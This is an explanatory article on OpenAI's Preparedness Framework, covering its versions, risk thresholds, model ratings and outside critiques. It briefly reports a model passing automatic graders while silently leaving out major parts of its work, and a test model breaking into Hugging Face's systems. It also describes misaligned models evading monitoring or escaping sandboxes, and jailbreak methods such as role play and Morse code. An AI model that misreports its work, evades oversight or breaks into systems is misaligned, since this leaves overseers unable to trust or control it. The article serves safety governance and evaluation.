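# OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: its versions, its decisions and who oversees it

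## What is the Preparedness Framework, and how did it come about?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding whether one of its AI models has become capable enough to contribute to harm on a very large scale, and what protections the company must have in place before it releases that model or develops it further. OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December 2023. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025, and OpenAI still applies it. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research, including work on their own successors. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. OpenAI wrote the framework and can amend it, and the company's own leadership makes the decisions under it.

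### The problem

A large AI model's abilities emerge from training rather than being programmed one by one, so the developer learns what the model can do largely by testing it. Many of these abilities can be used for good or harm. A model that helps a laboratory find a cure may also help someone make a pathogen, and one that finds software flaws for defenders can do the same for attackers. The developer has to decide how to handle these risks before release, while it still controls who can use the model and for what.

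In version 2, OpenAI plans for two main ways its models could lead to disaster. The first is through a malicious user, such as a terrorist who consults the model to debug work on a biological weapon. The second is through a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals or takes actions its developers and users did not intend. Such a model might carry out an attack by itself, and could do so inside the company before any customer had used it. OpenAI is also concerned about misalignment because a model that can act alone for long periods and evade the company's monitoring, or escape the sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) that confine it, could cripple OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

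The judgement is harder because security strong enough to stop a thief from copying a model takes a long time to build, so a company that waits until the model is dangerous has started too late. For that reason, OpenAI committed in the Beta to forecasting risks as well as measuring them. It also wrote that the study of catastrophic risks from AI had "fallen far short of where we need to be", and called its own estimates of most of the danger levels speculative.

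OpenAI chose to write down in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what it would do once a model had them. Staff work out how a model could lead to mass harm, pick the ability that would make that harm more likely, design tests for it, and base protections on the results. A model reaches one of version 2's thresholds for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it lets outsiders use a model that reaches this threshold.

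### The vocabulary

The policy depends on the term *severe harm*. In version 2 it means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A new pathogen as deadly and contagious as the worst that US health authorities list would qualify, since OpenAI says it could kill millions. OpenAI handles much smaller abuses, such as a gang stealing a few million dollars with chatbot-written emails, through its other safety policies.

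In 2023 OpenAI used the term *catastrophic risk*. The dollar figure was the same, but the definition described human harm only as "the severe harm or death of many individuals". OpenAI added that the term included existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The later wording is more exact and possibly narrower. An attack that killed three hundred people might have counted as "many" in 2023, but it falls short of severe harm as OpenAI has defined it since 2025.

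A *capability evaluation* is a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, or help a person do it. As an example, version 2 describes tests for biological weapons. They cover the five stages of making and using one (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. They also check whether the model can operate relevant tools, for instance to order precursor materials over the internet. The Beta sketches a different design, in which undergraduates with some biology coursework would try to write instructions for producing a dangerous agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and a GPT model. The difference in their success rates would measure how much the model helped. The sketch is only illustrative and has an X in place of each result.

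Since 2025 OpenAI has divided its evaluations into two kinds, according to the resources they require. Automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, run on every model the policy covers, and staff decide in advance what score would indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. If the company thinks it needs more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

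A poor score proves little unless the testers tried hard to draw out the model's full ability, which is called *elicitation*. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a public model could score poorly on a weapons test merely by refusing to answer, while an attacker who got around the refusals could use its full ability. Version 2 therefore calls for testing a variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights (its numerical parameters), testers should also retrain the model, because anyone could do the same after publication.

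OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better techniques. In one of the imagined scenarios at the end of the Beta, staff discover a much more effective way of prompting, rerun their projections, and find that the next model will reach the top level of cyber risk within six months.

*Safeguards*, which OpenAI mostly called mitigations in 2023, are measures that keep a model's capabilities from causing harm. If a model could coach a novice through making a known pathogen, OpenAI might train it to refuse such requests, use automated monitors to block suspicious conversations and pass them to human reviewers, and limit the most sensitive functions to customers whose identity it has checked. Safeguards against a model misbehaving on its own are different, such as cutting off its internet access or requiring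 a person to approve its actions.

The public sees the outcome mainly in the *system card*, the document in which OpenAI reports a model's safety tests. System cards are older than the framework, and the Beta listed them among OpenAI's existing practices. For more detail on dangerous-capability tests, version 2 refers readers to the cards for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, lists six launches for which the company had published results under the framework: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The disclosure rule in version 2 applies only to "major deployments", and OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety.

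OpenAI's staff test a model, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of employees from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

### Origins

In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI. Later that year, in the Beta version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) presented the framework as another way of meeting these commitments.

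That September, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, proposed a more specific model, in which developers would adopt "responsible scaling policies". A developer with such a policy commits in advance to match its protections to what its models can do, and to hold back when the protections lag. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, published one the same month. In October OpenAI announced a Preparedness team to study catastrophic risks, and in December it published the Beta, which credited the organisations that had already issued responsible scaling policies and urged the rest of the industry to do something similar.

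OpenAI has since acknowledged more outside influences. In version 2, it notes that its two main internal reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, parallel a feature of Anthropic's policy, and that a framework from Meta partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* names METR as the first to propose responsible scaling policies and says that OpenAI's own approach draws on the idea.

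The Beta had five parts. OpenAI would score each model's risk in several areas and keep the scores in a table; look for dangers outside those areas; refuse to release or further develop models whose scores stayed too high after mitigation; give the Preparedness team the daily work; and set up the SAG to advise the people in charge. The team was to send a monthly report to the SAG, the leadership and the board. OpenAI described the areas as "tripwires", the fewest it thought would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

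### From the Beta to the rewrite

In a February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said it planned to publish a new version of the framework later that year, with refined risk thresholds and mitigation strategies. Version 2 came out in April. OpenAI's main reason for the update was that it expected its models to become capable of posing severe risks soon. Until then, its tests had shown that even its best models, without safeguards, were too weak to pose such risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI was also releasing models faster, because advances in reasoning let it improve them without as much new training, and its testing had to keep pace. The change log has twelve entries, including a cut from four risk levels to two.

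On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document written to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It has a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, covering the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which the Preparedness Framework has left out since 2025. OpenAI carried over some wording almost unchanged, including the line about novices and biological or chemical threats, and the new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the gravest risks and may go beyond what the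 law requires.

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached Critical, the framework's top level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both developments on 18 August. The company said the same day that it was rewriting the framework, then at version 2, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

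Some coverage was unclear about which version of the framework OpenAI was revising. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the framework dates to December 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the twelve changes of 2025, which replaced the risk levels, the list of dangers and the way OpenAI judges its protections. The date does fit the chain of decision-making and much of the definition of Critical cyber capability, which OpenAI narrowed in 2025 but did not rewrite from scratch.

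| Date | Document | Purpose | Standing on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | First statement of the policy | Replaced by version 2 |
| 15 April 2025 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Current policy on severe harm | In use |
| 28 May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | Compliance with Californian and EU law | In use alongside version 2 |
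| 18 August 2026 | Rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | Revision for models at or near the Critical level | Announced, no text published |

### Where the rewrite stands

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, though it did not promise to. It had not done so by 1 September 2026, when it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first OpenAI model at that level, and the paper linked to version 2, from April 2025, as the framework being applied. OpenAI had announced the rewrite two weeks earlier, and version 2 says little about what adequate protection for a Critical model would look like.

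OpenAI has changed its practice in the meantime without publishing a new framework. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a training run before continuing it. Its ideal was a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", which may mean the rewritten Preparedness Framework or a separate document. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced.

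OpenAI kept using the old levels through the autumn. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company's running list of safety posts, OpenAI's *Safety*, includes a revised Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave) on 29 October, but no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. A web and news search on 4 December 2026 also found no third version, so the April 2025 text is still in force.

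## How did the 2023 scorecard work, and how did the first models score?

Under the Beta, OpenAI assigned its most advanced models one of four risk levels in each of four areas of danger and recorded the results in a table called the scorecard. Three rules, on security, release and further development, depended on the levels.

### Categories and levels

The four Tracked Risk Categories were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Persuasion meant getting people to change their beliefs or act on them, and OpenAI included its tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) here. Autonomy meant acting alone over many steps, which OpenAI saw as a precondition for a model to copy itself out of the company's control, gather resources or improve itself. The scorecard also had a row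 for "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet on the list. OpenAI scored the categories separately because a model may improve much faster in one than another, and a rise in any one category was enough to trigger the rules.

The definitions for weapons show how the levels worked. A model was Low if its information had "comparable utility to existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines. It was Medium if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that made existing experts better able to create a known threat, for example by supplying practical know-how or supplier details. It was High if it could enable an expert to develop a "novel threat vector", or if it gave meaningful help to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as a student who had taken introductory biology. It was Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable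 to the worst agents that US health authorities list. It was also Critical if it could help "anyone" create a known threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle "without human intervention".

OpenAI tolerated Medium because experts already have most of the knowledge they need, so a model that saves them time adds only a limited risk. It treated High as a much bigger step because far more people have taken a biology course than have a doctorate in virology, and because vaccines and other defences against a new agent may be weak or not exist.

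The other three categories followed the same pattern:

| Level | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with non-programming work, such as translation | Is about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Takes single actions when told to |
| Medium | Makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example twice as fast, on key tasks | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Reliably chains actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks in a small codebase |
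| High | Builds valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or runs a whole operation from a detailed plan | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Carries out open-ended, novel machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal | Can get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Survives and replicates in the wild, escapes with its own weights, or does AI research with no human involvement |

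*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early online review, welcomed the document but argued that the bars for Critical and for High autonomy were too high. It warned that a company that gets this wrong could lose everything. Under autonomy, for example, a model could reach Critical by being able to escape through the company's current security, and a company that first learns of this from a test has very little room for error. OpenAI's defence was its commitment to forecasting, which would make the rules apply before a model reached that level, so the forecasts are at least as important as the definitions.

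### Two scores for each category

For the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI's staff would test a model without safety measures, after making it as dangerous as they knew how. OpenAI called this the "worst known case". Staff would give the base model tailored prompts and also test versions fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular misuse, such as weapons work. OpenAI planned to run these tests before, during and after training, and whenever it more than doubled a model's effective computing power or made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

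For the post-mitigation score, staff would run the same tests on a version of the model with its protections in place. OpenAI expected this score to be lower than the pre-mitigation score. The company was to use the pre-mitigation score to judge how well it had to guard the model and how much its protections had to reduce the risk, and the post-mitigation score to judge whether they had reduced it enough.

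In the system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) explained that the Preparedness team mapped the results of "indicator" tests to likely risk levels. When a model met or came close to an indicator threshold, the Safety Advisory Group studied the data further before settling the level. The highest level in any category became the model's overall rating, so a model with one Medium and three Lows was Medium overall.

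The Beta's sample scorecard was only a template, filled in for an imaginary model. That model was rated Medium before mitigation and Low afterwards for both persuasion and autonomy, and Low throughout for everything else. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post that responded to the framework's launch, objected that it was unclear what OpenAI was doing at that point and noted that OpenAI had not yet launched the scorecard.

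### The three baselines

OpenAI attached three rules to the scores, which it called safety baselines.

The security baseline required OpenAI to harden its security against model theft if a model reached High pre-mitigation risk in any category, or if OpenAI forecast that it would. The company had to finish this work by the time the model reached High. Possible measures included limiting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in tightly controlled environments. Using the pre-mitigation score makes sense because a thief who has the weights can train the refusals away.

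Under the release baseline, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might be an effective mitigation, so a dangerous model could in principle go to a few vetted customers. It also defined deployment as release for external impact, so the rule did not cover its own staff's use of a model.

The development baseline allowed OpenAI to keep developing a model only if its post-mitigation score was High or below. If the company forecast that a model would become Critical, it had to have sufficient protections ready before the model reached that level. Safety work on the model could continue in the meantime. For a model that was Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that it would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness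 Framework* noted that OpenAI would eventually have to explain what evidence would be enough.

In an invented example, the Preparedness team forecasts during training that a model, M, will reach High for CBRN, so OpenAI starts tightening its security at once. When training ends, the team removes M's refusals, fine-tunes it on biology and gives it to undergraduates, who write much better instructions for making a known pathogen than they could with a search engine alone. M is rated High for CBRN, Medium for persuasion and autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity, which makes it High overall.

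OpenAI can't release M in this state but can keep developing it. It trains M to refuse weapons questions, adds monitoring and runs the tests again. If the students now do no better than they did with a search engine, the CBRN score falls and the company may release M. If M still gives them useful help, the score stays High and M stays inside the company, unless limiting it to vetted laboratories would reduce the risk enough.

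A few months later OpenAI plans a more capable version and forecasts that it will be Critical because it could guide people with no training. Before the new version reaches Critical, the company needs protections that bring it down to High. To release it, OpenAI would have to bring it down another level, to Medium.

### Why a refusing model's score proves little

The second round of testing is the weak point in this example because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Refusals will stop a student who asks once and gives up, but a determined person will rephrase the question, pretend to be a vaccine researcher, break the request into harmless-looking pieces, or look for a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past refusals. Before release, a company needs to know how hard it would be for this person to succeed, and the low score is almost no help with that.

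OpenAI tested deep research, a ChatGPT tool that carries out long research tasks on the web, on questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a version without safety training or web access scored above 20% in every category of question. The versions with safety training refused, and scored 0% on all the physical steps. But outside testers got around some of deep research's refusals on other topics with role play, euphemisms, Morse code and deliberate misspellings.

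OpenAI also gave o3-mini 108 questions in which it had to find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure. The version without safety training scored 18%, and the version with it scored 23%. The gap may well be noise, but safety training did not lower the score. Questions like these look harmless, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not stop it from helping someone who can describe a weapons problem as ordinary laboratory work.

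A better test would attack the safeguards directly. OpenAI did some of this outside the scorecard, for example by entering a near-final o3-mini in a public jailbreaking contest. Attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time on average against o3-mini and 1.9% against the larger o1. The contest covered topics such as extremism, self-harm and illegal advice, so the figures don't specifically measure safeguards against biological weapons requests. A patient attacker can also try more than once, which raises the chance of success.

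In the Beta, OpenAI did promise to look for the "worst known case" in the protected model too, which could have included jailbreaks. The Safety Advisory Group also didn't lower o3-mini's risk levels to reflect its refusals, and gave it the same levels after mitigation as before "to err on the side of caution". In version 2, OpenAI described the old approach as flawed. It announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that Capabilities Reports had replaced the scorecard and that it would verify its protections in separate Safeguards Reports.

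The flaw did no visible harm while the Beta was in force. None of the models in the table below scored above Medium, so the release baseline never relied on a score that refusals had lowered from High.

### The ratings, August 2024 to early 2025

These are historical results, which OpenAI's later models, including the Critical-rated Astra, have long since overtaken.

| Model | System card | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Autonomy |
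|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium (borderline) | Low |
| o1-preview and o1 | September and December 2024 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

The first models all scored Medium overall, although GPT-4o only just reached Medium in one category and deep research, about six months later, was Medium in all four.

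#### Persuasion

GPT-4o, which handles text, images and speech, narrowly reached Medium. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares how far the model's articles and chatbots moved people's opinions on selected political topics with the effect of articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive than the human material overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. That was enough to put the text version in Medium under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance.

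The voice version stayed at Low. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close, and asked which party they would support. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as clips made by humans, and conversations with it shifted opinion 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later the effects were close to zero.

By the time of o3-mini, OpenAI had a different main test of persuasion, which used posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Models wrote replies to the posts, and human judges rated how persuasive these were alongside real replies from the forum, giving about 3,000 ratings in all. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentile of human writers, and OpenAI would call a model clearly superhuman only above the 95th. In a simulated con, o3-mini without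 safety training persuaded GPT-4o to hand over money in 79% of conversations, but it got only 9% of the total available.

It is hard to judge from these results whether a model meets the Beta's description of High. A good reply on Reddit is evidence about Medium, the level of ordinary human writing. A model's ability to sway a whole country would depend partly on how many people it reached and for how long.

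#### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

OpenAI gave its first Medium here to o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* quoted the company's reasoning that the o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reported the same four levels. OpenAI later confirmed in the o3-mini card that o1 itself was Medium overall.

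The claim about non-experts mattered most, because meaningful help for people with basic training would have meant a High rating. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked what evidence OpenAI had for it. OpenAI argued that making a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skill that a model can't supply. But the post pointed out that OpenAI released o1-preview while still developing the laboratory test that would have measured this directly. Written questions can show that a model knows what an expert knows, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would help a novice do the laboratory work.

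The numbers are clearest for o3-mini, which received the same rating for the same reason. OpenAI gave it long-form questions on the five stages of making a biological weapon, written with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous agents. The version without safety training met the indicator, a pass rate either twice GPT-4o's or above 20%, on every stage except ideation. A panel of 46 biology experts compared models' answers with strong answers by human experts, and o3-mini beat the human baseline on accuracy, clarity and how easy the answers were to carry out. Seven other experts used the model for a week, and all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, although it sometimes made things up.

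On the laboratory side o3-mini was less impressive. Its 18% to 23% on the faulty procedures compares with a median of 42% for scientists with doctorates. On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how it scored 68%, ahead of most of the experts but behind their 80% consensus. GPT-4o had scored 69% on a similar set the previous summer and was rated Low, so this test can hardly have been what separated Low from Medium. (OpenAI may not have scored the two in quite the same way.)

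OpenAI also had ten specialists try to get help from o3-mini with nuclear and radiological weapons. Of 123 conversations, the specialists rated 61 Low, 54 Medium and 8 High, and reviewers later lowered all eight High ratings to Medium or Low. The company used no classified information and acknowledged that this limited what it could assess.

Less than four weeks after the o3-mini card, OpenAI wrote in the deep research card that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected them to reach High soon. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, deep research without safety training scored 62%, 21 points better than GPT-4o and well above the average human.

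#### Model autonomy

GPT-4o had been far below Medium on model autonomy. OpenAI gave it tasks a model would have to complete to replicate itself, such as using a cloud account to set up another AI model, and it finished none of them in 100 trials. It often completed a step like logging in to a machine, then spent a long time correcting its own simple mistakes.

OpenAI gave the first Medium for autonomy to o3-mini, mainly for its coding. It tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects in which the model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. A slightly earlier version of o3-mini solved 61% of the 477 problems used, with OpenAI's internal tools. The launch candidate solved 39% with a simpler, publicly available set-up, while o1, which OpenAI had rated Low for autonomy, solved 48% with the same set-up. Better tools were therefore a large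 part of the reason o3-mini reached Medium, and o1 might have come closer to Medium with them. The Beta's definition of Medium refers to well-specified coding tasks but gives no pass mark.

The evidence that o3-mini was not High is also weaker than it looks. Researchers asked it to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's own engineers had made, and it scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that the model was calling its tools incorrectly and kept trying to use one that didn't exist. If so, the score partly reflects a failure to elicit what the model could do. Other results were more informative. On some of the longer tasks, o3-mini passed the automatic grader, but closer inspection showed that it had left out major parts of the work without saying so.

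#### Cybersecurity

OpenAI's main cyber test was the capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The company sorted the challenges into high-school, college and professional levels. The results rose quickly, although the company changed the challenges and the number of attempts along the way, so the rows are not strictly comparable:

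| Model | High school | College | Professional | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| Deep research, no web access | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep research, with web access | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |

Deep research was the first model OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity. OpenAI found that, when given web access, the model had often looked up published solutions to the test challenges. Counting single attempts only, its success rate with web access was 56.8% on college challenges and 29.6% on professional ones. These rates fell to 39% and 17.7% when staff excluded the attempts in which it had found hints or answers. With those attempts excluded, web access made no clear difference. OpenAI based the Medium rating on scores the model could reach without the web, and added that the model would have missed High even on the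 most generous count.

OpenAI also cautioned against reading too much into the exercises. A capture-the-flag player knows that there is a flaw and usually has a hint about where to start, while a real attacker has to find a way in, combine several weaknesses and avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that releasing deep research posed no significant risk to the general public, and said it would build a more realistic simulated network for future tests.

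#### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but it scored lower on the scorecard than the smaller o3-mini and deep research. OpenAI built it by scaling up ordinary training, whereas o3-mini and deep research reason at length before answering. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* lists Medium for CBRN and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. In the same document, OpenAI reported no significant increase in safety risk over its existing models.

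### What Medium required

A Medium score required very little of OpenAI. None of the three baselines stopped it from releasing a Medium model or developing it further, and the security baseline applied only from High upward. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* pointed out that OpenAI had not committed to any special safety measures for o1-preview at Medium. Had o1-preview scored High, OpenAI would have had to add protections and confirm that they had brought the risk back down before releasing it.

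OpenAI did add protections to its Medium models and linked them to the ratings. For o3-mini, it listed filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to reason about safety rules before answering, monitoring more closely for weapons work and persuasion, and spending more on security. The model also refused certain political persuasion tasks. These measures were sensible, but OpenAI could have dropped them without breaching any of the baselines.

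The one exception was the security baseline, which applied as soon as OpenAI predicted that a model would reach High. OpenAI made that prediction for biology in the deep research card in February 2025. On a plain reading of the Beta, it then had to have hardened security in place by the time such a model arrived. OpenAI said it was investing more in safeguards and information security, but did not mention the baseline. In April it replaced the Beta with version 2, before it had published a High rating for any model.

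## What changed in the risk levels in April 2025?

Under the Beta, a model's rating could fall once OpenAI had added protections. Since version 2, the levels have described only what a model can do, and OpenAI judges the model's protections separately. The company also cut the four levels to two, redefined them, and changed the rule for releasing a High model.

### Two levels instead of four

OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because, according to its change log, they had no practical role in its preparedness work. That is a fair description of the Beta, whose three baselines set the same rules for Low and Medium models.

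Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had also reviewed the Beta, acknowledged this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* but regretted the loss of the lower levels. He had used them to place models on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical), putting GPT-4 Turbo at about 2.1 for cybersecurity. The lower levels also showed gradual progress, such as that from GPT-4o to deep research. Under version 2, both models would be below High, and readers would have to work out the difference from the test scores.

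The two remaining levels now have general definitions. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, such as terrorism with a known pathogen. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new route "with no ready precedent", such as a pathogen that nobody has had to defend against. The Beta defined the levels separately for each category, and its only general description of Critical was as the maximum level of concern.

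### What High and Critical trigger

| Level | Before release | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| High | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Security controls while OpenAI develops the model |
| Critical | The same | Safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |

The required safeguards vary by category. A model rated High for biology needs strong protection against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs the same protection, and also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally, because it might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring.

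Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the attention to misalignment inside the company a big improvement on the Beta, which had one sentence about it. But he noted that only the cybersecurity category clearly triggers these safeguards. Version 2 also lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" when a model is High in any category, so it's unclear what a High rating in biology would require. Mowshowitz thought models with High biological capabilities should also have to meet the misalignment requirements.

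At the Critical level, OpenAI wrote in all three categories that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Under the Beta, it could keep developing such a model if its protections reduced the risk to High. OpenAI decides what the new standard is and when it has finished writing it, so the rule may be less strict than it sounds. Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at this level, and he argued that any pause has to come before a model reaches it. OpenAI partly provided for that by requiring extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will become Critical.

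### Biology and chemistry

| Level | 2023 framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Enables an expert to develop a "novel threat vector", or helps anyone with basic training to create a CBRN threat | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", helps "anyone" to create a known threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a CBRN threat without human intervention | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |

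The 2023 definition of High had two parts, and OpenAI removed the one about helping experts create new threats. Suppose a model could help a virologist design a new agent that was harmful but not especially deadly. The model would have been High in 2023. Under version 2 it isn't Critical, because the agent isn't dangerous enough, and it isn't High unless it also helps novices with known threats. OpenAI had included the expert part as an early warning, reasoning in the Beta that a weak new threat is a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. The new wording fits the general definitions better, since High is now about existing routes to harm, but it removes that early warning below Critical.

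OpenAI also stopped counting help to "anyone" as Critical. In 2023 it had justified the old wording by saying that help for anyone would make these weapons as accessible as possible. In the earlier example of model M, OpenAI forecast that the next version would be Critical because it could guide people with no training. Under version 2, it would only be High. OpenAI would still need security controls during development and safeguards before release, but it wouldn't have to halt development.

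A smaller edit removed chemical threats from the automation part of the definition of Critical, which now mentions only biological ones. Under the 2023 definition, a model that could run the whole synthesis of a known nerve agent by itself was Critical. OpenAI gives biological tests priority because biological threats could do more harm, and it uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but not biology might therefore be harder to detect.

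The 2021 baseline, by contrast, makes the risk levels easier to reach. The Beta compared models with "existing resources", and it was unclear whether those would come to include earlier chatbots. If they did, each new model could be slightly better than the last without any of them ever counting as a meaningful improvement. OpenAI fixed the comparison at 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the gains from successive models add up and a rival's chatbot can't raise the baseline.

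Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI had strengthened the biological thresholds and that they made more sense than before. The fixed baseline supports that view, but the deletions don't. None of the twelve entries in the change log covers the removal of help to "anyone" or of the expert part of High, and Mowshowitz warned that the log was incomplete. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that the new definition doesn't make clear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them.

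### Cybersecurity

| Level | 2023 framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Develops "high-value exploits against hardened targets" without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
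| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal | Does the same in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal |

In the 2023 version, whether a model reached High depended mostly on the quality of the attacks it made possible. OpenAI's example was breaking into an iPhone without its owner tapping anything, and the level excluded weaker exploits that criminals could already buy cheaply. Version 2 puts the emphasis on the number of attacks, so a model that automated thousands of ordinary break-ins could now reach High, though it might not have under the old wording.

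Mowshowitz thought the cyber thresholds had been reworded but were essentially unchanged. He still worried that High was set too high and that a model might move quickly from High to Critical. Stein-Perlman found the definition of High vague, and pointed out that a model might make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything. The Beta's Medium level covered this case, since it included doubling the speed of skilled attackers. In version 2, OpenAI writes that a model can remove bottlenecks "including by" automation, so OpenAI could count a large boost to human attackers as High, but the wording doesn't require it to.

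The new definition of Critical is easier to meet because it covers fewer systems. No test could show that a model can break into all software, so the old wording, read literally, would probably never have applied. The new wording, "many", is more realistic, but OpenAI doesn't say how many systems that is or which ones count as critical.

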